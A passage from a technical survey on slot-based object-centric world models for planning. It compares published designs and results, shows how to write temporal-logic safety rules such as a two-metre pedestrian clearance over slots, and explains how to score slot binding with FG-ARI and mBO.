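This planning objective covers only the end of the rollout, so a plan that passes a centimetre from an obstacle scores as well as one that stays far from it. A rule such as "stay two metres from every person", however, has to hold at every step.

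The cost also adds up the squared errors of all slots, so it does not depend on which slot holds which error. Suppose a plan would leave a pusher 3 units from its goal and a block 4 units from its goal. If slot 1 holds the pusher's position and slot 2 the block's, the cost is 3² + 4² = 25. If instead slot 1 holds 0.6 × pusher + 0.8 × block and slot 2 holds 0.8 × pusher − 0.6 × block, the slot errors become 5 and 0, and the cost is still 25. The planner would rank every plan as before, but anyone who read slot 2 as the block's position would wrongly conclude that the block had reached its goal. This is the rotation from Klindt and colleagues' theorem, applied across slots. Slot Attention makes such a thorough mixture unlikely, since each slot draws mainly on its own part of the image, but the planning cost does not penalize a milder one.

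### Four designs

Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024), in *SOLD*, keep image reconstruction. They first train a SAVi encoder on video of a robot moving at random, then train the encoder and the dynamics together on the agent's own experience. Predicted slots have to match the slots of the real next frame and also decode into the real next image:

loss = ‖Ŝ − S‖² + ‖ô − o‖²

Here S and o are the real slots and image, and Ŝ and ô are the predicted ones. The model trains on rollouts of its own predictions, which makes it more robust to its own errors. SOLD trains a separate network on imagined 15-step rollouts to choose actions, so it doesn't search at decision time.

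The encoder had to keep training because random motion rarely lifts a block off the table, and when the encoder was frozen, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstructed images. A street model could fail similarly on a person in a posture that its training footage lacked. But further training changes what the slots contain, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests on every readout afterwards.

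*Causal-JEPA* keeps the encoder frozen and changes the prediction task. During training, it hides the recent history of some slots, leaving only each one's earliest state to identify the object. The predictor has to fill in the missing history from the other slots, as well as predict the future. This discourages it from just extending each object's own motion and ignoring collisions. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding solids with questions about them, hiding four of seven slots raised accuracy on "what if" questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, hiding four slots lowered it from 41.1% to 34.1%. The paper's theoretical argument for masking assumes that each slot corresponds to one object, which an audit has to establish. Masking may also be bad for safety, since it rewards the model for inferring one object's movements from its neighbours'.

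Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, separate what an object looks like from where it is. Their model extracts a set of slots from some reference frames and then holds them fixed. Only the masks change over time, and together they approximate the feature vector of each image patch n:

featureₙ(t) ≈ Σₖ maskₖₙ(t) × slotₖ

The predictor outputs the next masks, and the planner compares them with the goal's masks using optimal transport, which measures how far each mask would have to move. If a predicted mask and its goal don't overlap, a cell-by-cell comparison gives the same result whether they are two cells apart or ten. Transport scores a move by its squared distance, so the two cases score 4 and 100 per unit of mask, and the planner can identify which plan ends closer to the goal. Slot-JEPA completed 93 of 108 simulated robot-arm tasks, while a model that predicted patch features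 completed 38.

Predicted masks suit an audit because the centre of each mask gives a position in the image without a trained readout. But patches join a slot based on their content, so two similar pedestrians could share one. The centre of their joint mask would then lie on the empty road between them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot may combine several objects or hold only part of one.

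GOLeWM learns its encoder and dynamics together, without reconstruction or a pretrained network. A model that only has to predict its own latent states can do so trivially by making every state the same. To prevent this, Donninelli and Panizon also combine the slots into one vector for the whole scene. The model has to predict this vector, and training pushes the vector's overall distribution towards a Gaussian. A further loss, content contrast, encourages each slot number to select similar-looking content in every frame and every video. This suits tasks where the same objects always appear, such as one pusher and one block, but not street scenes, where a slot cannot always hold the same pedestrian.

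The designs leave an auditor with different evidence about a predicted state:

| Design | Encoder while the dynamics train | What shows where an object is predicted to be |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | Continues to learn, with reconstruction | A decoded image and a mask for each slot |
| Causal-JEPA | Frozen | A trained readout |
| Slot-JEPA | Frozen | The predicted mask |
| GOLeWM | Learns together with the dynamics | A trained readout |

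### Do slots help planning?

Donninelli and Panizon tested GOLeWM on PushT and three other simulated tasks. In Two-Room, an agent must pass through a doorway; in Reacher, an arm must match a target pose; and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They compared GOLeWM's results with published results for scene-centric models. DINO-WM predicts the features of every image patch, using a frozen pretrained network. LeWM, Sub-JEPA and PLDM learn their latent states from pixels. The table gives success rates in percent.

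| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, planning over slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| GOLeWM, planning over the scene vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Same slot design, trained to rebuild images | 99.8 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| Sub-JEPA | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
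| LeWM | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| PLDM | 97.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 79.5 |

The top two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same trained models. Planning over slots did better by 9.8 points on average and by 20.7 points on OGBench-Cube. Having slots is not enough, since slots trained to rebuild images (third row) did worse than Sub-JEPA, which has no slots.

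Other experiments are less favourable to slots. In *Causal-JEPA*'s own PushT tests, DINO-WM succeeded in 91.3% of trials. Replacing its patches with slots, and changing nothing else, cut that to 60.7%. Using a different predictor raised the slot model's success rate to 76.0%, and adding masking raised it to 88.7%, still slightly below the patch model. Planning was much faster with slots, which contained about 1% as many numbers as the patches. Planning 50 trials took 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM. The slot-based agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* performed roughly as well as the slot-free agent it was based on.

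SOLD had its largest advantage on tasks that require comparing objects. When a robot had to find the object whose colour differed from the rest and then reach, push or lift it, SOLD averaged 74.6% success. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading agents without slots, averaged 33.1% and 17.3%. The three were much closer on tasks where the target was simply red: SOLD averaged 89.4%, DreamerV3 81.7% and TD-MPC2 84.2%.

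### Does better binding help?

The slot models above differ in too many ways to show whether binding itself matters. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) isolated binding more carefully in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*. They saved versions of a SlotContrast encoder at several points during training, with slots ranging from poor to good across these versions. They trained the same kind of world model on each version and ran the same planner on PushT.

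Planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI, which measures how well slots group the pixels of labelled objects, and 0.94 with mBO, which measures how closely the masks fit. Planning success levelled off once the slots were good. Better binding is a plausible cause of the rise, but the saved versions also differed in how long they had trained. Longer training may have produced more accurate positions as well as cleaner masks, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

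They also compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, whose slots on PushT broke objects into pieces and mixed them with the background. *Causal-JEPA* had reported good planning with VideoSAUR slots, and Nazirjonov and colleagues suspected that two additions were compensating for them. One was masking. The other was proprioception, the robot's own reading of its position, which the model received as an extra input. They trained every combination and measured success in percent:

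| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots masked | One masked | Two masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast (well bound) | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| SlotContrast (well bound) | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR (poorly bound) | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR (poorly bound) | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Without proprioception or masking, well-bound slots had a ten-point advantage. With proprioception and one masked slot, the poorly bound slots reached 85.3%, level with the best SlotContrast result. Masking helped only when a weak encoder also had proprioception, and it did serious damage without proprioception. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that the masked model relied on the robot's reported position as a shortcut, instead of on the object interactions that masking should have taught it.

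The relationship between binding and planning was much weaker on OGBench-Cube, where planning success levelled off early. Slot scores started high because the large robot arm dominates them, while the small cube that the task is about contributes little. The task is also lenient, since the cube only has to end up within 4 cm of its target, and an agent acting at random succeeds 48% of the time. The model with well-bound slots succeeded 72.7% of the time, about 25 points above random.

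### Good planning with poor binding

In the table, two models scored 85.3% on planning, although one had slots that followed the objects and the other had slots that broke them up. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the planning score whether a model's slots follow objects. A rule written over individual slots might work on the first model, but would have little to refer to on the second.

Donninelli and Panizon's tests of GOLeWM's components suggest the same thing. When they removed content contrast, the masks overlapped more and separated objects less clearly from the background. PushT success fell from 98.3% to 97.0%, well within the variation of about three points between sets of trials. They trained one model per variant and judged the masks from an example image, so this comparison illustrates how binding affects planning but doesn't measure it. They say their runs don't establish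 whether attention quality correlates with planning success. The PushT model whose pusher slot also revealed much of the block's position still succeeded in at least 93% of trials.

In another case, SOLD's slots split the robot into three parts, including its gripper jaws, and the agent still outperformed competing methods on most tasks. That division may even help with control, but to check a rule about the distance between the robot and a person, someone would have to include all three slots.

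These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.96 because that correlation comes from a range that includes very poor slots. A planner needs the slots together to contain the relevant positions and to predict how actions change them. Very poor slots may lose that information, in which case planning fails. Once the slots contain it, dividing it more cleanly among them helps planning only a little but helps an audit a great deal.

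A low planning score is therefore a reason to look for binding errors, but it doesn't prove that there are any. GOLeWM's success fell to 1.3% without the loss that keeps its scene vector's distribution Gaussian, and that loss is meant to prevent trivial predictions rather than to improve binding. A high score shows that the model is useful for reaching those goals, but the auditor still has to measure binding directly.

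### Changes of colour, camera and shape

Nazirjonov and colleagues also tested whether slots make planning more robust. They trained each model on one standard appearance of the scene, then changed one property at a time. On PushT, they varied the objects' colours, sizes and shapes, and the background colour. When objects changed appearance, the model with well-bound slots did best, DINO-WM's performance dropped moderately, and LeWM's performance collapsed. Changing the background colour hurt all three, LeWM most. Every model failed when the objects changed shape, because a new shape changes what happens when the pusher makes contact.

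On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM's success rate dropped almost to the random agent's 48% when the background colour changed or the camera turned by five degrees.

Slots seem to explain only part of the robustness. DINO-WM has no slots, but like the slot model, it uses frozen pretrained features, while LeWM does not. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that these features are probably the main source of the robustness. Slot-JEPA, which also uses a pretrained encoder, had similar trouble with shape. Its success rate fell from 92% on PushT trials to 58% on trials with unfamiliar shapes.

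All these figures measure planning. They don't show whether each slot stayed with the same object when the colours changed, which matters for a fixed roadside camera because light, weather and clothing differ every day.

### How few objects these tasks contain

GOLeWM used two slots for Two-Room and Reacher and four for PushT and OGBench-Cube. Nazirjonov and colleagues used four slots for PushT and three for OGBench-Cube. PushT has a pusher, a block and a marked target, and the harder SOLD tasks have three to five objects besides the robot. With so few objects, each usually looks distinct and stays in view, and the engineer knows in advance how many slots to provide.

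A busy street may have forty people and vehicles, many of them similar and partly hidden. The computation for that many slots is manageable. Relational attention compares each slot with every slot, including itself, so going from 4 slots to 40 raises the number of comparisons from 16 to 1,600. By comparison, DINO-WM's 196 patches already require over 38,000. Finding the objects is harder, and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes decomposing realistic scenes as a major barrier to real-world use of its method.

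Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most earlier slot-based agents were not built for scenes where objects appear and disappear. They trained their agent on first-person views from a simulated robot, where this happens constantly. Their model gives the static background its own learned vector, which leaves the slots free for objects. Because the encoder returns slots in random order, predicted slots are matched to observed ones during training. The agent outperformed leading agents without slots, but the evidence is again task performance in simulation.

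### New combinations of familiar things

No training set contains every combination of people, vehicles and clothing that can appear on a street. Supporters of slots often argue that a model that represents objects separately should handle new combinations better. According to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), relatively little research has tested object-based world models on unseen combinations of objects. The best evidence comes from related problems.

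Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested models on still images from three artificial worlds. They defined each object by properties such as shape, size and material, and kept some combinations out of training. For example, a model might see red cubes and blue spheres in training and then have to answer questions about blue cubes. The "easy", "medium" and "hard" training sets contained progressively fewer combinations. They gave a question-answering network either 256 patch vectors from the pretrained network DINOv2 or seven slots made from those vectors.

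With a small question-answering network, slots were almost always better than patches. On one of the worlds, CLEVRTex, accuracy at medium difficulty was 71.1% with slots and 58.8% with patches. A larger network removed most of the difference. Patches then scored higher on the easy set, 85.4% to 82.5%, and both scored about 55% on the hard set. Slots also needed fewer training images. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalize better when data, variety or computing power is limited. This is an advantage for readouts that engineers must train on little labelled footage.

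In a control experiment that matters more for an audit, they gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object, as if slots and readouts were both perfect. After training on the hard CLEVRTex set, its accuracy on new combinations was still at most about 80%. Perfect binding would not have been enough, because the question-answering network had learned from too few combinations.

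*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) also found that object-centric models can handle new combinations of properties, though an important limitation remains. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that an autoencoder must handle new combinations if its decoder has a suitable structure and its encoder and decoder remain consistent with each other on those combinations. The theorem does not cover GOLeWM, which has no decoder.

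A world model also has to combine familiar situations with unfamiliar actions. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five world models without slots, which were trained on recordings of experts doing one task and then given a different task in the same environment. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to steer around the block that the experts in PushT always approached. The training data contained each position and each action, but many of the pairings were new, and the models trained on PushT did poorly.

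Nam and colleagues then replaced the camera images with the true positions of the objects. Planning held up on Avoid-T and similar tasks that required only free movement, which suggests that a good object-level state would help. On tasks that required contact with an object, planning still got worse and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand, so binding slots to objects correctly would not be enough if the model has not learned the dynamics.

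The cause they propose is worrying for a safety check. If experts nearly always take the same action in a given situation, a model can fit the recordings without learning what the action does. It can learn

p(next state | state) = ∫ p(next state | state, action) × π(action | state) d(action),

where π describes the experts' habits. Careful drivers slow down near pedestrians. A model trained on their driving may predict that the car will slow down even when the plan says to accelerate, and the two-metre check would then approve the plan. Nam and colleagues looked for this by keeping the state fixed, swapping in other actions and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less in situations where the experts' behaviour was most predictable. With slots, an auditor could run the same test on the car's slot alone, and compare its predicted position with where the car really goes under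 each action.

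## How to write a safety specification about individual objects

Engineers already write formal rules about individual objects for driverless cars, whose object detectors and trackers output a list of labelled objects for every camera frame. They can write the same kind of rule about slots if each slot can serve as one entry on that list.

### Languages for detectors and trackers

Such rules use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and ◇φ means that it holds at at least one of those steps. A common version, Signal Temporal Logic, applies these operators to measured quantities such as speed. It needs a fixed list of quantities, so it can't handle frames with arbitrarily many objects, as *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) points out.

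Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, removed that limit. A TQTL rule can range over all the objects in a frame and refer to each one's class, identity and detection confidence, but it can't express spatial relations such as overlap. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) added these in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, creating Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). They cite the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but its software kept changing its classification of her, so it couldn't predict her path.

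STPL has four main ingredients:

- **A data-object stream** is the input. It is a sequence of time-stamped frames, each with a set of objects. Every object has an ID and attributes such as a class C, a class probability P and a bounding box.
- **Object quantifiers** range over the objects in a frame. ∀a means "for every object a", and ∃a means "for some object a".
- **Frozen time variables** store a moment for later use. In ∀a@x, the variable x stores the current frame, and a keeps the attributes it had then. Later in the formula, τ − x is the number of seconds since that frame and F − x the number of frames.
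- **Spatial operators** treat bounding boxes as sets of points. A formula can ask whether two boxes intersect, how large the intersection is, or how far apart two points are.

### A cyclist who becomes a pedestrian

STPL's first example requires that a new object get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write this as follows, with class 0 meaning "not yet classified":

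□ ∀a@x. [ (C(a) = 0 → ψ₁) ∧ (C(a) > 0 → ψ₂) ]

ψ₁ = ◇( τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) > 0) )

ψ₂ = □ ∀b. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) → C(b) = C(a) )

The formula applies to every object in every frame. If the object has no class, ψ₁ requires it to get one within one second and to have one from then on. If it has a class, ψ₂ compares that stored class with the class of the object with the same ID in each later frame.

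The formula is stricter than the English version because ψ₁ uses ∃, which requires the object to exist in every later frame. A car that is classified in time and then drives out of view therefore violates the formula. ψ₂ uses ∀, so it requires nothing once the object has gone.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the formula on six frames, 0.04 seconds apart, from KITTI, a public driving dataset. A detector supplied the classes and boxes, and they assigned the IDs by hand. Object 2 starts as a cyclist:

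| Frame | Class of object 2 | Probability | Left and right edges of box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The formula fails at frame 2, where the class changes. The boxes in frames 1 and 2 share 76% of their combined area, so this is almost certainly the same cyclist with a wrong label. The change in frame 4 occurs because the ID moved to another detection. The box is suddenly half as wide, and it closely matches the box of object 3, a pedestrian, in frame 3. The formula treats both changes as the same violation, although in a slot model the first would be a readout error and the second an identity switch. An auditor has to look at the boxes or masks to tell them apart.

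Some rules can find mistakes without correct labels to compare against. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formulas requires that if a confidently detected object disappears when it isn't near the image's edges, it must have gone behind another object. Checking KITTI's own annotations against this formula exposed inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of 21 sequences. An auditor could run a similar rule on slots before anyone labels the footage.

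### What monitoring costs

A monitor is a program that checks a formula against a stream. Monitoring is PSPACE-hard for STPL as a whole, so no known method is fast on every formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore focus on "almost arbitrarily nested" formulas, which a monitor can check in polynomial time if the number of object variables is fixed. A formula in this fragment may freeze one moment and then another inside it, but after freezing the second it may not refer back to the first.

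Monitoring time depends more on the number of objects than on the length of the video. If a frame holds up to N objects and a formula nests v object variables, the monitor may have to try Nᵛ combinations. With three nested variables, doubling the number of objects should multiply the work by eight. On 25 frames, the measured times were 0.06 seconds for 5 objects, 0.44 for 10, 2.4 for 20 and 20 for 40. A formula with one object variable took 0.008 seconds on 200 frames with up to 24 objects.

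Those checks ran on recorded data. PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, checks a live stream against a formula written in a logic closely related to STPL, and stores only the frames needed to evaluate it. In a driving simulator, it took less than a millisecond per frame with ten objects.

One of its two test formulas shows how easy it is to get a short rule wrong. It is meant to require that each object's box overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As printed, it requires only that some object b in the previous frame satisfy "if b is the same object as a, the boxes overlap". Any object other than a satisfies this because the "if" part is false, so the rule can never fail when the previous frame has two or more objects. A correct version would require the condition to hold for every b.

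### The two-metre rule over slots

For a world model, the rollout takes the place of the data-object stream. Each predicted step contains K slots, and readouts supply the attributes. The rule "at every step, every slot read as a person is at least 2 m from the vehicle" becomes:

□ ∀k. ( class(sₖ) = person → dist(sₖ, v) ≥ 2 )

Here sₖ is slot k at the current step and v is the vehicle's planned position and outline. The class readout returns "person", "car", another class or "no object". The distance readout returns the shortest distance along the ground, in metres, between the object and the vehicle.

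Checking this takes little compute because the formula has one object variable. A rollout of 25 steps with 40 slots needs 1,000 checks. A planner that tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds would need 9 million checks, which is still little compute compared with running the model.

Suppose one slot is read as a person, at distances of 3.1, 2.4 and 1.8 m over three steps. The formula fails at the third step. A planner can use more than this yes-or-no answer if the monitor also reports a margin, which temporal logic calls robustness:

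ρ = minimum, over all steps and all slots read as a person, of dist(sₖ, v) − 2

Here, ρ is −0.2 m. STPL so far returns only true or false, but Signal Temporal Logic has long had margins like this one. A planner could use them to prefer a plan that passes at 3 m over one that passes at 2.01 m.

A slot passes automatically if the class readout does not label it a person, so the rule misses any person the readout misclassifies. An engineer can make the rule more cautious by replacing "class(sₖ) = person" in the "if" part of the formula with "P(sₖ is a person) ≥ 0.05". The two-metre limit then applies to any slot with at least a 5% estimated probability of being a person, but it will also raise more false alarms.

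In the street example with the roadside camera, the car itself is in a slot. If its position has to come from that slot, the rule needs a second variable:

□ ∀j ∀k. ( (class(sⱼ) = car ∧ class(sₖ) = person) → dist(sⱼ, sₖ) ≥ 2 )

This version holds whenever no slot is classified as a car, so the specification should also require that some slot is classified as a car, □ ∃j. class(sⱼ) = car, while the car is in view.

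### Why the formula does not name slot 3

Slots are exchangeable, so if slot 3 holds the pedestrian on one run, it may hold something else on the next. A rule that slot 3 must stay two metres from the car may therefore not apply to the pedestrian.

The quantifier avoids this problem. ∀k applies the same check to every slot and joins the results with "and", which gives the same answer in any order. For any reordering π of the slots,

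φ(s₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(s_K) = φ(s_π(1)) ∧ … ∧ φ(s_π(K)).

Naming a slot is reasonable only when training gives each slot a fixed role and the scene always contains the same objects, as in PushT.

A specification that quantifies over all slots also applies to the spare ones. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) removes spare slots by deleting any slot whose average attention over the image is close to zero, then applies logic to the rest. That works for visual puzzles but could be dangerous on a street, where the slot for a distant pedestrian might be deleted. A pedestrian who fills one patch of a 14 × 14 grid has an average attention of about 0.005. A safer design keeps every slot and uses the class readout's "no object" output to identify the spare ones.

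### Following an object without an ID

Some rules need memory, such as "wait until the pedestrian who stepped out has left the road". If slots reliably keep their objects, the slot's number can serve as an ID. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe an alternative for trackers with unreliable IDs, which treats two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. Adapted to slots, with ○ meaning "at the next step", it looks like this:

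□ ∀j@x. ○ ∀k. ( (mask(sⱼ) ∩ mask(sₖ) ≠ ∅ ∧ class(sⱼ) = class(sₖ)) → φ )

φ is whatever must hold for an object and its successor, for instance that it has not jumped more than a metre. The formula needs a region for each slot, so it suits Wen and colleagues' Slot-JEPA, which predicts a mask for every slot along the rollout. Other models would need a trained readout for an object's extent.

The method assumes short time steps. At 25 frames per second, someone walking at 1.5 m per second moves 6 cm between frames, far less than the width of their body. If the world model predicts in steps of half a second, they move 75 cm per step, and their old and new masks may not overlap. The formula also cannot link a pedestrian's masks from before and after a car hides the pedestrian.

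The KITTI frames show why the classes have to agree as well. The narrow pedestrian box in frame 4 lies entirely inside the cyclist's box from frame 3, so overlap alone would match it to both the cyclist and the pedestrian. But because the formula requires the classes to agree, it can't test whether an object's class stays stable. When the cyclist's label changes to "pedestrian", the two detections no longer count as the same object, and the rule doesn't apply to them.

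In standard temporal logic, "p until q" also requires q to happen, which causes a problem in short rollouts. If the pedestrian is still on the road when a three-second rollout ends, the rule fails even though the car waited throughout. The same problem arises in *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark of safety rules for robot arms, with rules such as "after touching raw food, do not pick up ready-to-eat food until sanitized". *SafeManip* uses a weak until, (p until q) ∨ □p, which is also satisfied if p holds to the end.

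### Five conditions the formula relies on

The formula ranges over slots, but the safety rule is about people. To get from one to the other, write Bₜ(k, p) for "slot k is bound to object p at step t". The formula relies on five conditions, which must hold for predicted slots as well as for those the encoder produces from an image:

1. **Every relevant object has a slot.** For each p there is some k with Bₜ(k, p). A pedestrian absorbed into the background breaks this condition.
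2. **It has only one slot.** If Bₜ(j, p) and Bₜ(k, p), then j = k. Fragmentation breaks this condition.
3. **It shares the slot with nothing else.** If Bₜ(k, p) and Bₜ(k, q), then p = q. Merging breaks this condition outright, and leakage breaks it in a weaker sense.
4. **It keeps the slot over time.** If Bₜ(k, p) and p is still in the scene at the next step, then Bₜ₊₁(k, p). An identity switch breaks this condition.
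5. **The readouts are correct.** If Bₜ(k, p), then class(sₖ) is p's class and dist(sₖ, v) is p's distance from the vehicle, or an underestimate of it.

By condition 1, every person p has a slot k at each step. By condition 5, the class readout labels slot k as a person, so the formula requires the slot's distance to be at least 2 m. Also by condition 5, the person is then at least 2 m away in the predicted scene. Whether the prediction comes true depends on the model's dynamics, as it would without slots.

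Conditions 2 and 3 don't appear in this argument, but condition 5 is hard to meet without them, because a single class and distance can't describe two people merged into one slot, or a whole person when the slot holds only the legs.

The two-metre formula depends on condition 4 only indirectly. It checks each step separately, so the result would be the same if two slots swapped their entire contents between steps. But many models estimate an object's speed from its slot's past, so if two objects switch slots during the input video, their histories can get mixed up and spoil the prediction. Rules that use information from earlier steps depend on condition 4 directly, unless they track objects by overlap.

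STPL depends on similar conditions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for most of their formulas that the detector always detects objects and that each tracked object has a unique ID. Real detectors don't fully meet these assumptions, as object 2 shows, but developers train them to do so using human labels. Slot models usually have no such training, so an auditor can't assume that any of the five conditions holds.

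### Joining slots to logic

Researchers have connected learned slots to logical rules, mostly to classify images. The clearest example is DeepObjectLog, which Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) present in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*. It learns from images that each have one label for the whole picture, such as the sum of its handwritten digits, and no labels for individual objects.

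Slot Attention proposes the objects. Small networks give each slot a probability of being a real object and a probability for each class. ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, takes these values and a rule for adding digits. It adds up the probabilities of every combination of objects and classes that would produce the correct sum. Training increases this total, which makes the slots more likely to hold whole digits.

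DeepObjectLog got 90% of sums right on digit combinations absent from training, compared with 13% for Slot Attention with an ordinary classifier and 36% for a system with the same logic but no slots. However, its accuracy on the objects themselves was only 65%. The model can misread the digits and still get the sum right, for example by reading 3 and 4 as 2 and 5.

In a test with playing cards, the label "pair" shows that two cards share a rank but not which one, so a model could consistently swap kings and queens and still label every hand correctly. A rule can help slots form around objects without teaching the readouts what people mean by "king" or "person", so readouts trained this way still need testing against labelled objects.

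An engineer could use the same method for a probabilistic version of the two-metre rule. Suppose slot 1 has a 90% chance of being an object, an 80% chance of being a person if it is one, and a 10% chance of being within two metres. The probability that it breaks the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 7%. If the figures for slot 2 are 50%, 40% and 50%, its probability is 10%. The chance that at least one slot breaks the rule is 1 − 0.928 × 0.9, or about 16%. This calculation treats the slots as independent, which is wrong if they represent two halves of the same person.

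### No published check on slots

No published work appears to check a safety specification on the slots of a world model. *Slot-MPC* (2026) predicts slots and plans with them, but it scores plans by their distance from a goal rather than by a formula. Delgrange proposes a research agenda in which agents learn world models and verify them against temporal-logic rules at the same time. *SENTINEL* (2025) checks temporal-logic safety rules on simulated household robots and similar agents, and limits the rules to facts that current simulators can supply.

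The closest work on learned representations uses rules about whole images instead of individual objects. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write rules about an image's embedding, the vector that a pretrained network computes from it. "The robot is near the obstacle" becomes "the current image's embedding is within ε of a reference image's embedding", where labelled examples help to set ε. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025), an earlier paper on the same logic, says this makes it easy to specify "go to an area like this image" without an object detector. But the logic has no quantifier over objects, so it cannot directly express "every person". Kapoor and colleagues call writing specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

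A successful check of the two-metre formula would cover only the rollouts it ran on. Proving the formula for a whole range of starting conditions is much harder. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives this kind of proof for an emergency-braking system, using a learned world model without slots. The method solved all of the greyscale version of a benchmark and over 80% of the colour version. The colour result relied on replacing the perception network's attention layers with convolutions, because attention is much harder to verify. In ten hours of computing, the method verified 120 of the benchmark's 10,000 cells with convolutions and 55 with an attention network of similar size. Slot Attention and most slot predictors are built on attention, so a proof about slots would probably face the same difficulty.

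## How to score slots against labelled objects

To check whether slots match objects, an auditor needs footage in which people have outlined every object. The outlines have to follow the specification's definition of an object. If the specification counts a person and their pram as one object but the outlines separate them, a slot that correctly holds both will be scored as wrongly merging two objects.

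Most papers on slots report two scores, FG-ARI and mBO, which both compare masks. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) found in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* that mask scores are a weak guide to how useful slots are for answering questions about images.

Before scoring, the auditor assigns each pixel to the slot with the highest mask value there. The choice between attention masks and decoder masks can change the score. On MOVi-C, a set of rendered videos of everyday objects, the model in *SPOT* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2023) got an FG-ARI of 57.9% with its attention masks and 52.3% with its decoder masks. If the specification uses positions read from slot vectors, the attention masks are more relevant because they show where each vector's content came from.

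### The formulas

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, works with pairs of pixels. It discards every pixel that the labels mark as background, which leaves N pixels. Write C(n) = n(n − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among n pixels, and count three kinds of pairs:

- O is the number of pairs in which both pixels belong to the same object.
- S is the number of pairs in which both pixels belong to the same slot.
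- T is the number of pairs that share both an object and a slot.

If slots of the same sizes received their pixels at random, T would be E = O × S / C(N) on average. The score measures how far T exceeds this chance level:

FG-ARI = (T − E) / ((O + S)/2 − E)

A perfect grouping scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

Mean best overlap, mBO, takes each object in turn. It finds the slot whose mask overlaps the object best, measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the two regions share divided by the number that either covers. It then averages over the G labelled objects:

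mBO = (1/G) Σ_g maxₖ |object_g ∩ maskₖ| / |object_g ∪ maskₖ|

### A 100-pixel example

Suppose 40 of a frame's 100 pixels show a car, 10 show a pedestrian and 50 show the background. FG-ARI uses only the 50 car and pedestrian pixels, which form C(50) = 1,225 pairs. Of these, O = C(40) + C(10) = 780 + 45 = 825 pairs lie within one object.

If the model splits the car into two slots of 20 pixels each and keeps the pedestrian in one slot, then S = 190 + 190 + 45 = 425. Every pair that shares a slot also shares an object, so T = 425 too. The value expected by chance is E = 825 × 425 / 1,225, or about 286. FG-ARI is therefore (425 − 286) / (625 − 286), or about 0.41. The car's best overlap is 20/40 and the pedestrian's is 1, so mBO is 0.75.

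The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| What the slots hold | FG-ARI | Car's overlap | Pedestrian's overlap | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in two halves, pedestrian whole | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Car whole, pedestrian in two halves | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Car whole, pedestrian in the background's slot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Car and pedestrian together in one slot | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
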